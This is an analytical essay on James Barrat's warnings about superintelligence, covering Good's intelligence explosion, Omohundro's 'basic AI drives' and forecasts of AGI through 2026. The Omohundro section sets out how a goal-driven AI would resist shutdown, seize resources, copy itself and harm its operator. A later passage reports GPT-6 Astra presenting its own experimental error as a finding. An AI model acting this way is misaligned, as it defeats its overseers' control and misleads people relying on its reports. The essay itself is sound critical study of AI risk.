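# James Barrat's essays and commentary on AI risk after Our Final Invention

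## James Barrat, his book and the warnings he answered

James Barrat (born 1960) is an American documentary filmmaker and author who warns that machines smarter than people could escape human control and end the human era. He first made the case in his book *Our Final Invention: Artificial Intelligence and the End of the Human Era*, published in October 2013. Over the next year and a half, Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates voiced similar fears, and in April 2015 Barrat wrote an essay for the Huffington Post taking their side. He kept giving interviews and talks on the subject for years, and published a second book about AI, *The Intelligence Explosion*, in 2025.

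Barrat came to AI from outside the field, with a philosophy degree and a career making films for National Geographic, PBS and Discovery on subjects like the Gospel of Judas and the tomb of Herod. One of his films was about AI, and in 2000 he interviewed the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke. In a statement about his book that a blog reprinted under the heading *Our Final Invention* (2016), Barrat remembers Kurzweil and Brooks as "casually optimistic". Kurzweil told him that intelligent machines would be no alien invasion, "because they'll be made by us". Clarke, at home in Sri Lanka, told him that "intelligence will win out" and thought it only a matter of time before machines dominated mankind.

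Barrat gave a slightly longer version of Clarke's point, the one that stuck with him, in *A conversation with James Barrat*, an interview published by the blog Mountain Beltway in March 2017. In this version, humans steer the future because they are the smartest creatures, not the strongest or fastest, so once machines are smarter, the machines will steer. Barrat introduces it with "He said something like this", so it is a paraphrase from memory, some seventeen years later. His speakers' bureau, Macmillan Speakers, opens its page *James Barrat* with the line and credits it to Barrat. The argument rests on a single case, humans among the animals, and computers differ from apes in many ways that could matter, such as needing people to keep the power on. Still, it prompted Barrat to ask AI developers what could go wrong.

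He told the same interviewer that he chose a book over a film because a good discussion of AI contains too much information for a film. He also blames movies for some of the public's calm about AI, since audiences have watched humans beat robots so many times that they assume someone is handling the problem.

### The thesis and its terms

Barrat states his thesis in the book's first chapter, which the science fiction site Reactor carries as an excerpt. He writes that AI "could drive mankind into extinction", and he thinks this is likely unless people start preparing very carefully now. He argues that companies and governments are spending billions to reach human-level AI with too few safeguards. Soon after one of them succeeds, someone (or some machine) will build an AI smarter than any person. That AI would protect itself and gather resources, because doing so serves almost any goal, and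 nothing guarantees that it would care about people. Barrat points out that it could harm people without hating them, just as people plow under the dens of field mice without hating the mice.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means a machine roughly as capable as a human across most intellectual tasks. Superintelligence, which Barrat often calls ASI (artificial superintelligence), means a machine far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual tasks. The intelligence explosion is the idea that a machine able to design better machines would start a rapid chain of self-improvement, and it is why Barrat expects superintelligence so soon after AGI. He told Mountain Beltway that he thinks of intelligence as the ability to learn and to reach goals in many kinds of unfamiliar surroundings, and he explicitly excluded emotional intelligence.

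### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

The explosion idea belongs to I. J. Good, a British statistician who broke German codes alongside Alan Turing in the Second World War. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, used "ultraintelligent" for what people now call superintelligent. The famous passage is a few lines long, and its steps are these:

1. Define an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
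2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, including machines better than itself.
4. Those machines could do the same again, and human intelligence "would be left far behind".
5. The first such machine is therefore the last invention people ever need to make, as long as it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

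Writers who quote the passage tend to drop that last condition. Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from the book on the site io9, puts it back, and reads it as an admission that people won't work out how to control the machine by themselves. It is a strange sort of safeguard: people would have to trust the machine already in order to learn from it how to keep it trustworthy. Barrat also restores the paper's opening sentence, in which Good says human survival depends on building such a machine early. (Good later took that back.)

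Good also replied to those who expected progress to stop at the human level. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had remarked that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains the usual way. Good agreed that a machine with only ordinary human intelligence would be uneconomical, but he thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent one for double the money. The doubling figure looks like a guess. His guess about the hardware has held up much better. In his paper's abstract, he expected the first ultraintelligent machine to use "vast artificial neural circuitry", and today's leading AI systems are all neural networks.

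Barrat calls Good's passage a "simple and elegant proof", but it isn't a proof. Steps two and three are hard to dispute once the definition is in place, while step four needs a further assumption, that improvements don't get harder to find faster than the machine gets better at finding them. An example in Barrat's first chapter illustrates this, although he doesn't use it that way. He imagines an AI called the Busy Child that rewrites its own program every few minutes and becomes 3 percent more intelligent each time. These gains compound, so about 234 rewrites multiply its intelligence by a thousand. At roughly twelve minutes per rewrite, this takes two days, which is the time Barrat gives. If each rewrite instead gained a tenth less than the one before (3 percent, then 2.7, then 2.43), the machine would keep improving forever but never get more than about 35 percent above where it started.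 Whether there is an explosion depends on which of these curves is closer to the truth. Good's 1965 passage doesn't settle this, and Barrat assumes the first.

(Not all the arithmetic in the chapter holds up this well. Barrat describes microscopic machines that copy themselves every minute and a half and number 68 billion after ten hours. Doubling at that rate, they would get there in 54 minutes. The ten-hour figure fits a copying time of nearly seventeen minutes. Nothing in the thesis hangs on it.)

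### The warnings of 2014 and 2015

When the book appeared, the subject was still slightly disreputable. Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophic risks, reviewed it for Scientific American and noted that the argument had so far stayed mostly within "science fiction and a small circle of scholars and enthusiasts". That December the columnist Matt Miller assured his readers that the worriers "aren't cranks". He named two of them, Skype co-creator Jaan Tallinn and the British scientist Martin Rees, who had together launched a center at Cambridge to study existential risk.

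In April 2014, Hawking published an article in the Huffington Post with Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They timed *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines* (2014) to the opening weekend of the Johnny Depp film *Transcendence*, and warned that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction would be "potentially our worst mistake ever". The Independent also ran the article, with Hawking's name at the front of the headline and a summary that called success in creating AI the biggest event in human history and added that "it might also be the last". Barrat dates the piece to May, so he probably used the newspaper's version.

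Musk came next, tweeting in August 2014 that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes" and recommending *Superintelligence*, a new book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk* reported that he recommended Barrat's book as well. The CEO Library quotes him as saying that *Our Final Invention* "is also worth reading". According to the blurb at Barrat's speakers' bureau, Musk gave it a much stronger endorsement, naming it one of five books everyone should read about the future.

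Musk made headlines on October 24 when he took questions at a conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) quotes him more fully than its headline, which dropped two qualifications: Musk said that if he had to guess at "our biggest existential threat", it was "probably" AI. He also compared developing AI to "summoning the demon", a phrase Kedmey (2014) used in the title *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over?*, Musk wanted governments to start regulating the technology, and said that HAL 9000, the murderous computer of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, would be "like a puppy dog" next to what was possible. The same article quotes an investor, Roger McNamee, who thought the worry irrelevant compared with government surveillance and unwinnable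 wars, and expected people to ruin the planet long before anyone got AI to work.

Hawking spoke again in December 2014, telling the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". Shermer's *Apocalypse A.I* quotes this line alongside Musk's. Hawking's reason was essentially Good's. The Conversation reported that he expected an AI, once humans had developed it, to "take off on its own" and redesign itself. Somewhat ironically, the interview also covered Hawking's new communication system, which predicted his next words from his past ones.

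In January 2015 Gates answered questions from the public on Reddit. *Not Worried About Artificial Intelligence?*, in the online magazine Good (no connection to the statistician), covered the session. Shermer quotes the sentence that was widely repeated: "I am in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence." Barrat's HuffPost essay adds a fifth name, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Of the five, he quotes only Hawking.

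Barrat found it "hard to think of a historical parallel" to all this. He also counted "two Nobel prize-winning scientists" among the protesters, apparently by mistake. Wilczek has a Nobel Prize, but Hawking never won one. The author's note on an archived copy of the article by Hawking, Russell and colleagues lists Hawking as a winner of the 2012 Fundamental Physics Prize.

The line-up is weaker evidence than it looks, mainly because these people didn't reach their conclusions independently. CSER's *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligence Machines*, the center's notice of the article, shows that Hawking, Russell and Tegmark were all advisers to the Cambridge center that Tallinn and Rees had launched. Musk had recommended Bostrom and Barrat to his followers two months before he spoke at MIT, but when Barrat cited Musk in 2015, he didn't tell readers that Musk had endorsed his book. Russell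 was also the only one of the group who did AI research for a living. This doesn't make the warnings wrong, but the case for them has to rest on the argument, with the names as a reason to read it.

### What Barrat wrote, and what he told interviewers

The famous names brought Barrat a bigger audience. On December 2, 2014, CNN interviewed him about Hawking's remarks, and Time listed him among five "very smart people" who thought AI could bring the apocalypse. Despite this coverage, only one signed essay by Barrat on AI can be found from between his first book and the early 2020s, the one in the Huffington Post. Its surviving text is undated, but Steve Omohundro, an AI scientist whose research Barrat relies on in the essay, posted a grateful notice about it on April 9, 2015. The notice, *Huffington Post article supporting our work!* (Omohundro, 2015), says that Barrat "just wrote" the essay.

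Barrat's pieces on Reactor and io9 are extracts from his 2013 book, though they read like magazine features. The statement about Kurzweil, Brooks and Clarke is a short pitch for the same book. He wrote a new preface for the 2023 edition, saying he was frightened.

Most of Barrat's other commentary is in interviews, which began the day the book came out and ranged from the BBC World Service to Coast to Coast AM, a radio show that also covers UFOs. The one in Smithsonian Magazine's *What Happens When Artificial Intelligence Turns On Us?* is typical. In it, Barrat says "we must develop a science for understanding" superintelligent machines before sharing the planet with them, a sentence he uses almost word for word in his pitch for the book. He went on Future Strategist, a podcast by the economist James Miller, in the summer of 2016 and appeared in the documentary *Do You Trust This Computer?*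 in 2018. His speakers' bureau lists the Smithsonian piece and two others by headline, without bylines, so all three could be mistaken for Barrat's own articles. The other two are a column by Matt Miller and an essay on the book by the psychologist Gary Marcus.

The talks are harder to assess, because the surviving record is mainly the bureau's description and praise from the hosts. Barrat's standard lecture, "Can We Share the Planet with Smarter than Human Machines?", covers autonomous weapons, privacy and lost jobs as well as extinction. He gave talks at Purdue, the University of Richmond and the College of New Jersey, and spoke to about 350 people at the Kegley Institute of Ethics. In the 2017 interview he said that he took this work seriously as part of his "mandate to get the word out", and that good speakers on the subject were scarce. He also kept making films on other subjects, including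 a PBS documentary on Zika and Ebola in 2016 and another on suicide in 2022.

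## The argument of the Huffington Post essay

Barrat's HuffPost essay, about a thousand words long, opens with the famous people warning about AI. It then gives autonomous weapons and mass surveillance as examples of the harm AI could do in the near future. Barrat argues that a larger danger will come later, when AI learns to do AI research. He cites Good, who came to fear the machine he had once thought people needed, and Omohundro, who argued that such a machine would resist being turned off. He ends by asking for money for safety research.

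The case for worrying about superintelligence depends mostly on the claim that a superintelligent machine would by default work against people. It would still hold without the steps about celebrities and killer robots.

### Famous names and near-term dangers

Barrat opens with warnings from people who are not only famous but also know the technology. Gates and Wozniak helped build the industry they were now warning about, and Russell co-wrote its standard textbook. People in that position have little to gain from frightening the public, so when several of them give warnings within a year, it makes sense to hear them out. Barrat claims little more than that before turning to what they are worried about and whether everyone else should worry too.

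Barrat left out some of his best evidence. In January 2015, many AI experts signed an open letter from the non-profit Future of Life Institute that called research on making AI robust and beneficial "both important and timely". *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) includes the letter in a chronology. The letter would have helped Barrat answer the obvious complaint that only one of the five people he named was an AI researcher, although its tone was far milder than his.

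Barrat's summary of the warnings fits Gates poorly. Barrat says that Gates and the others warn that humans will lose control of machines and "be enslaved or exterminated by them". *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Courses* (2017) quotes Gates as saying that machines will first do many jobs without being superintelligent, which should be good if people manage it well, and that a few decades later their intelligence will be "strong enough to be a concern". Gates doesn't mention extermination in these remarks. He also puts the problem decades away, which Barrat mentions a few lines after his summary as a reason other people give for dismissing the warnings.

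Barrat's miscount of Nobel laureates matters less. It makes the line-up look grander, but nothing in the argument depends on it.

Barrat then borrows a distinction from Hawking and his co-authors, who wrote that AI's short-term impact depends on who controls it, while "the long-term impact depends on whether it can be controlled at all". (Boyd quotes the full sentence in *Thinking Machines*, an episode of a University of Houston radio series.) For the short term, Barrat calls AI a dual-use technology, one that can do great good or great harm depending on who uses it and why. He compares it to nuclear fission, which is used in both power plants and bombs.

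He adds that such technologies are only as harmful as their users' intentions. This is too simple even for fission, since the Chernobyl disaster happened without anyone intending harm. It also fits badly with the rest of the essay, where the danger is a machine that does damage although its makers meant well. A week after Barrat's essay, CSER's *Bill Gates and Elon Musk on the "Huge Challenge" of Artificial Intelligence* (2015) reported an interview in which Musk used the nuclear comparison better, saying that releasing the energy is easy but containing it safely is very difficult.

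Barrat writes that more than 50 nations are developing battlefield robots, and that the most sought-after will choose and kill targets without a human deciding. He reasonably asks how such a robot would tell a soldier from a civilian, and who would answer for its mistakes. He gives no source for the figure of 50. The defense analyst P. W. Singer had spoken of more than forty countries working on military robotics in 2009, so a figure above 50 is plausible for 2015. But such a count includes bomb-disposal robots and remotely piloted drones, so it doesn't mean that 50 countries were building machines that make the "kill decision", though a quick reader would assume so. Barrat also doubts that these weapons would obey "international humanitarian law or even laws governing armed conflict", which are two names for the same body of law.

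The passage on the National Security Agency (NSA) has a bigger legal mistake. Barrat says that Americans' phone records are personal property protected by the Fourth Amendment, and that the agency got around the warrant requirement by breaking into Yahoo's and Google's overseas cables. But the Supreme Court ruled in 1979, in *Smith v. Maryland*, that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in the numbers they dial. The cable taps, which The Washington Post revealed in 2013 from Edward Snowden's documents, were real, but they were separate from the bulk collection of phone records. Barrat is surely right that no human staff could read so much data, though he never says which AI tools the agency used or how capable they were.

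None of this weakens the point about dual use, which is hardly controversial, but it also does little to support the point about superintelligence. A government that misuses data-mining software has full control of it, so Barrat still has to show how anyone would lose control of a superintelligent system.

### From IBM's Watson to an intelligence explosion

Barrat argues that the techniques behind killer robots and data mining also help people shop, translate and navigate, so companies will keep improving them for ordinary reasons. He lists what machines could already do in 2015 and asks how long it will be until one "masters the art of A.I. research and development". Once one does, he argues, the intelligence explosion that Good described will follow.

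Barrat could have argued this step more strongly. AI research consists largely of reading papers, writing programs, running experiments and judging the results, and businesses will pay to automate all of these tasks. A company that automates them for its customers has also automated much of its own research, even if it never set out to build a machine that improves itself. Barrat leaves readers to work this out and relies instead on his list, but the impressive half of that list is about a single product, IBM's Watson.

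IBM's Watson was a question-answering system that beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Barrat writes that it was studying for "the federal medical licensing exam", doing legal discovery faster than junior lawyers, outperforming high-level business analysts and beating humans at finding lung cancer in X-rays. IBM did train Watson with medical students at the Cleveland Clinic, but the exam isn't federal, since the states license doctors. Barrat gives no source for the claims about lawyers and analysts, and the one about analysts is too vague to check.

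The X-ray claim looks wrong. Watson's best-known cancer work at the time was with text. It went through patients' records and medical literature and suggested treatments. In August 2015, four months after the essay, IBM announced that it would pay $1 billion for Merge Healthcare, a medical imaging company, so that Watson could gain the ability to "see".

Watson did badly in medicine. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent about $62 million on a Watson project and shelved it without using it to treat patients. In 2018 the health news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described "unsafe and incorrect" treatment recommendations. IBM sold most of its Watson Health business to an investment firm in 2022.

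This weakens the list more than the argument, which requires only that some machine, not necessarily Watson, become good at AI research. Language models, which work differently, later did some of what Barrat expected of Watson. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, comfortably passed practice versions of the medical licensing exam. But a reader in 2015 who took the list at face value would have thought machines were much closer to doing research than they were, and Barrat had no other evidence of how close they were.

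### Good's change of mind

Barrat then says that I. J. Good, who conceived the idea of an intelligence explosion, came to fear it. Barrat spends three sentences on this in the essay and refers readers to his book. His evidence is a single document, and Barrat explains in the book how he obtained it.

After Good died in April 2009, Barrat drove to Blacksburg, Virginia, where Good had taught statistics since 1967, to talk to Good's friends. One of them was Leslie Pendleton, Good's assistant and close companion for about thirty years. She told Barrat that Good had changed his mind about the intelligence explosion, but she didn't remember the occasion until Barrat's last day in town. In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society had given Good its Computer Pioneer Award and asked him for a biography. Good sent one, but nobody read it aloud at the ceremony, and Barrat thinks that probably only Pendleton knew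 it existed. She gave him a copy, which he read in his car.

Good wrote the biography playfully, in the third person. In it he recalls his 1965 claim that human survival depended on building the machine early, and adds that he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction'". His reason is that international competition makes it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, and he writes that he "thinks we are lemmings".

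IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good* confirms the award, listing him as a 1998 recipient for his wartime codebreaking and his work on early computers, but it doesn't mention extinction. The philosopher John Gray quotes the passage in *The human era is ending* (Gray, 2023), but he isn't a second witness, because he was reviewing a new edition of Barrat's book. Gray also supplies a motive that isn't in the lines he quotes, that Good expected machines to rewrite the parts of their programming that kept them friendly to people. The story therefore rests on Barrat and Pendleton. There is no particular reason to doubt it, since Barrat names his witness, describes the document and quotes it at some length.

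The essay slightly overstates Good's passage. In 1998 Good "suspects" extinction, but the essay says he "feared it would annihilate us". Barrat also says Good feared that nations would build superintelligence "without safeguards", though the passage doesn't mention safeguards.

Good's change of mind was also less sudden than Barrat's phrase for it in the book, a "late-in-the-game U-turn", suggests. Good's 1965 paper already included the condition that the machine be docile. Five years later, in *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) stressed both the promise and the dangers of an ultraintelligent machine, which he expected within a few decades, and suggested founding an association to deal with the dangers. He seems to have worried about the machine for most of his life, but by 1998 he no longer thought people would stop in time.

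Good's reason for changing his mind in old age is more useful than the change itself, which isn't evidence about machines even though the idea was his. Near the start of the essay, Barrat mentions people who think the danger is baseless because "we would never be so foolish" as to let machines slip out of control. He never answers them directly, but Good's point about competition is the best reply in the essay. Each country can see the risk and still press on, because it expects its rivals to.

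### Omohundro's basic AI drives

Competition might explain why people would build a dangerous machine. To explain why the machine would be dangerous, Barrat draws on Omohundro, who claims that superintelligent machines will develop basic drives whether their job is to mine asteroids, pick stocks or run the water supply.

The idea comes from a short conference paper, *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008), which challenges the assumption that an AI with a harmless goal will be harmless. Omohundro's standard example, which he explained to an audience in Memphis in March 2008, is a robot that plays chess. The transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), begins by broadly defining an intelligent system as one that tries to achieve a goal by taking the actions most likely to achieve it. The goal can be anything, and the system can run on neural networks, logic or something else.

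Omohundro then argues that such systems will become more consistent over time. He imagines someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This person drives in circles forever and never gets anywhere better. A machine that can rewrite itself has a reason to remove flaws like that, because they use up resources and gain it nothing. In the end it would behave like the rational agent of economic theory. It would give each outcome a number, called its utility, and choose the action with the highest expected utility:

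EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

In words, multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability, given the action, and add up the results.

If the chess robot's utility is the number of games it wins, it has a reason to resist being unplugged. Omohundro gives no figures, but suppose the robot wins ten games a day and could run for another 1,000 days. Allowing the unplugging is worth 0, because the robot wins no more games. Resisting with only a 1 percent chance of success is worth 0.01 × 10,000, or 100 games, so the robot resists even though nobody gave it a fear of death. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) concludes that if the roboticist keeps trying to unplug the robot, it has a reason to kill him, since nothing in its utility counts against murder.

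The other drives come from the same calculation. Computing power and money would help the robot win games, so it would have a reason to break into computers and rob banks. It would resist anyone who tried to make it care about checkers as well, because then it would play less chess. It would copy itself as insurance. It would also have a reason to improve its own algorithms, so a machine that cares only about chess could start the intelligence explosion Good described even if nobody had planned one.

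All this requires a machine that can predict the effects of its actions in the world. An ordinary chess program evaluates only positions on the board and has no information about being unplugged. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018) summarizes Omohundro's paper as being about AIs "of the kind we already have", but he limited his claim to "sufficiently powerful" systems.

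He also allows exceptions. A machine whose goal is to turn itself off won't protect itself. A machine facing shutdown might accept a change to its goals as the lesser evil, much as a criminal agrees to rehabilitation to stay out of prison. The wording of a goal also matters. If the robot's goal is to raise the number in its register of games won, it can change the number without playing chess.

More important for Barrat's essay, Omohundro's drives are only defaults. In the 2013 article he defines them as tendencies that a system will act on "unless something explicitly contradicts them". Suppose the designers of the chess robot subtract 200 games from its score whenever it resists. Resisting is now worth 100 − 200, or −100, so the robot lets them unplug it. But if a cleverer robot has a 10 percent chance of winning the struggle, resisting is worth 1,000 − 200, or 800, so it resists again.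 A penalty that works on a weak machine can fail on a stronger one. This is a small version of the control problem, which is how to keep a machine acting as its makers intend when it is more capable than they are.

Barrat's summary gets the logic right but presents a default outcome as a prediction. "They'll fight us to survive, and they won't want to be turned off," he writes. He qualifies this in the next sentence, saying that the machines' drives will be on a collision course with ours "unless we design them very carefully". But the essay uses the line about fighting as a heading, without the qualification. Barrat also calls the argument "important research", which might suggest experiments, but it was reasoning about machines that didn't exist yet.

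Omohundro can sound as alarming as Barrat, but he expects the problem to be less difficult. He told the Memphis audience that a chess robot "will try to stop you" from unplugging it. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he asks whether giving machines goals that fit human values is impossibly difficult, and answers, "I've seen no evidence that it's extremely hard", though he warns that simple fixes tend to bring the same behavior back in a more complicated form. His answer to whether people should therefore avoid building autonomous systems is "Of course not!" He wanted machines with cooperative goals, and laws to restrain them much as laws restrain human sociopaths. He also proposed "Safe-AI Scaffolding", in which people use limited, provably safe systems to build more powerful ones. Barrat's essay includes none of this, but Omohundro apparently didn't mind, since he called the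 essay "powerful".

### Products before safety

Barrat ends by quoting a question from the 2014 article by Hawking and his co-authors: surely the experts are doing everything possible to get the best outcome? He answers "Wrong", as they did. In the original, which the blog post *We should take Skynet seriously* quotes, they then imagine aliens texting that they will arrive in a few decades, and people replying that they'll leave the lights on. They say that hardly anyone studies the problem seriously outside four small non-profit institutes. One of the four, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, repeated the passage on its own website. These institutes stood to gain from the complaint, but they were also well placed to know how few people worked on the subject.

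Barrat drops the list of institutes and blames the developers, who "with few exceptions" are "developing products, not exploring safety and ethics". He gives no spending figures. He then asks whether some fraction of the trillions of dollars that AI products should soon create could go to the ethics of autonomous machines and solving the control problem, but he doesn't say how large a fraction or who should pay it. The request is modest for someone who thinks extinction is likely. In the interview that CSER reported a week later, Musk wanted "vastly more effort" to go into AI safety than into advancing AI.

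The request to fund safety research makes sense only if the careful version of Omohundro's argument is right, and superintelligent machines will fight people unless somebody designs them well. If they would fight people whatever anyone did, the research would be pointless. But if good design can prevent this and nobody yet knows how to do it, the research is very valuable and has to come before the machines.

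## His forecasts, comparisons and proposed remedies

In the HuffPost essay, Barrat asks how long it will take a machine to master AI research but doesn't answer. He said more about this in interviews.

### Dates for AGI

In the Smithsonian interview about his first book, Barrat offered a scenario more than a forecast, asking readers to imagine half a dozen companies and nations with computers as intelligent as people "in as little as a decade". He was more definite in March 2016, when he said in an email interview that AGI would probably arrive within two decades, by 2036 (Del Valle, 2016, *Filmmaker explores dangers of advanced artificial intelligence*). A year later, in *A conversation with James Barrat*, he said that no one could get the date right, but estimated about 2030, in agreement with Kurzweil, and possibly as early as 2025.

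He compared this with a poll of AI makers he had taken several years before. Their mean date was 2045, a small number said 2100, and an even smaller number said never. A mean can't include "never", and a few late answers can shift it a lot. If nine people say 2040 and one says 2100, for example, the mean is 2046. The typical answer may therefore have been earlier than 2045, but Barrat's own date was still well before the mean.

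Deep learning had changed his mind. It trains neural networks with many layers on large numbers of examples instead of relying on rules that programmers write. While Barrat was writing his book, the AI developer Ben Goertzel told him that the field needed a technical breakthrough. By 2017 Barrat thought that deep learning was probably that breakthrough. Once a breakthrough has happened, a forecast no longer has to allow for a wait of unknown length, only for the remaining development work. Barrat also expected neural networks to lead to software that programs itself, which would bring the intelligence explosion closer too. He was right about the method. Three months after the interview, Google researchers published the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models.

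His early date has passed. In a May 2026 radio interview, WXXI's *The journalist who saw the AI threat coming* (2026), Barrat said that AGI "hasn't been created yet". But when OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra that September, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said that AGI was here, according to the newsletter Latent Space. In November, Ethan Mollick's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) called Anthropic's newest model "almost" AGI. Mollick's definition is stricter than Barrat's in that the machine must match most human experts rather than an ordinary person, but looser in that it only has to do so at intellectual tasks that people do on a computer.

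Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, ran a more concrete test by giving models the work of its own staff. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the first round used 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Epoch graded the results against a list of requirements it would expect an employee to meet. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, found that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of these requirements on average. Epoch would still have rejected every piece of work or sent it back. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other models and limited their output so tightly that 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models.

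In November 2026 Epoch tested six models, including two newer ones. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. All six failed partly because of how Epoch chose the tasks. It had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that job.

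By late 2026, AI had come close to what Barrat meant by AGI but had not clearly reached it. His main date of 2030 looks much more plausible than it did in 2017, and more plausible than 2045.

His forecast of what happens next has held up less well so far. In 2017 he called AGI "a landmark, not a stepping stone", which people would probably pass "at a thousand miles an hour". But there may be no single moment when AI reaches human level, because its abilities are uneven. GPT-6 Astra, the model that wrongly identified its own error as a discovery, had scored 97.6 percent on the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. In 2026 Barrat still expected a human-level machine to double its intelligence every few days or months, though there is no unit for measuring this. Twenty monthly doublings would make it a million times more intelligent than people, a figure he often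 uses, in under two years.

Barrat told WXXI that his big mistake was expecting the government to build AGI before private companies did. He had expected this because the NSA had a secret budget of $50 billion. (That was roughly the 2013 budget for all the American intelligence agencies, and the NSA got about a fifth of it.) He somewhat overstates the mistake, since in November 2013 he told Science Book a Day (2013) that human-level AI was "job number one" for Google and IBM as well as the NSA, and called Google's project "the Manhattan Project of intelligent machines". By 2017 he was saying that the best programmers had gone to the companies, though the military had plenty of money.

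### Nuclear fission

Barrat's favorite comparison is between AI and nuclear technology, including the Manhattan Project. In 2013 he told Science Book a Day that AI, like nuclear fission, would be hard to live with and that "not everyone can be trusted with it". *James Barrat on the Singularity, AI and Our Final Invention* (Danaylov, 2013) lists the topics of an interview from that October, including why Barrat saw AI as more like ballistic missiles than video games.

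He told the story at more length in 2017. In the 1920s and 1930s, he said, people thought of fission as a source of free energy. Then they turned it into a weapon, used it, and kept a gun pointed at their own heads for fifty years. He said AI was still in its "honeymoon phase", with its creators handing out useful products, but the weapons were already in the labs.

Barrat's comparison of AI to nuclear fission gets the dates wrong. Chemists in Berlin discovered fission in December 1938. The United States dropped the bomb less than seven years later, and it took another nine years for a reactor to supply power to an electricity grid. The weapon came before the useful product, whereas with AI the order has mostly been the reverse. The comparison does support the narrower point that discoverers' hopes have little influence on what governments do with a discovery in a war, but not the idea that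 a machine might escape human control and pursue its own goals, because a bomb has no goals.

Barrat also said in 2017 that the world would have been better off if fission had not been developed in secret, and he wanted AI developed in the open. His 2025 book, *The Intelligence Explosion*, is less favorable to openness. It includes a comparison, which Kirkus Reviews calls chilling, between releasing open-source code and publishing the plans for a nuclear bomb. The two views are compatible if the public should know what companies are building and how they test it, but should not be able to download it. However, the line between disclosing information about AI and releasing it is hard to draw, and the fission example doesn't show where it should be.

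A deeper difference is what the builders knew. Before the first atomic test, physicists at Los Alamos, where the United States designed the bomb, asked whether it could set the atmosphere on fire. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a skeptical talk about AI risk, explains that two nitrogen atoms forced together release energy, so the reaction might have kept itself going. The physicists calculated a satisfactory margin of safety, and they could trust the answer because they understood the laws involved fairly well. They could also measure the average number of further fissions that each fission sets off in an ordinary chain reaction. The reaction grows if that number is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1.

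Whether an intelligence explosion happens depends on a similar number, as the Busy Child example showed, but nobody has a theory that predicts it. That counts against any developer who says everything will be fine, and also against Barrat when he talks as if the explosion were certain.

By 2026 Barrat himself was pointing out a limit of the comparison. He told WXXI that people can mostly clean up after an atom bomb within a few generations, but once AI goes off, "you cannot clean it up". This holds only if the machine is out of control, which is disputed. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, instead compares AI to electricity and the internet, and rejects treating it as a separate species.

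### Films in which humans win

In his book, Barrat complained about movies in which humans beat the machines, and in 2017 he said that they had "inoculated us from real concern about AI". He made the same point about the public with a comparison on After On, a podcast that the novelist Rob Reid made to accompany his 2017 novel. The podcast's *The Dangers of Superintelligence* quotes him asking people to imagine the Centers for Disease Control issuing a serious warning about vampires, and saying that it would take a while for the laughter to stop.

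These explanations differ, since people in the first believe in the danger but assume that someone will deal with it, while those in the second don't believe in it at all. Barrat gave a third in 2013, when he said that the public had "only been fed the good news" about AI. That is an odd claim, because the public grew up with stories about killer robots. Humans don't always win in these stories, either. In *Ex Machina* (2014), which the 2017 interviewer brought up, the machine outwits both men studying it and escapes. Films also did a lot to spread the worry. Barrat met Clarke while working on a documentary about *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and for years he talked of turning his own book into a film.

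If films did make people immune to worry about AI, the effect wore off. Michigan Public's *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh* (2025) put the subject on an ordinary public radio site, and noted that Anthropic's chief executive was among those who had signed a 2023 statement acknowledging a "risk of extinction from AI". Hollywood hadn't changed its endings, but ChatGPT had come out, which suggests that many people had been calm mainly because the AI they knew wasn't very impressive. Barrat still makes the comparison with films. In 2026 he told WXXI that in a movie the hard-bitten heroes would defeat the AI monster at the last moment, and that this won't happen in real life.

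### What he wanted done

Barrat's first remedy was to develop a science of superintelligent machines before anyone built one. In 2017 he said that people "must learn to control them before we create them". But companies built large language models first, and researchers are now trying to work out what goes on inside them. Barrat told WXXI in 2026 that leading scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, admit that they don't understand these systems in any detail.

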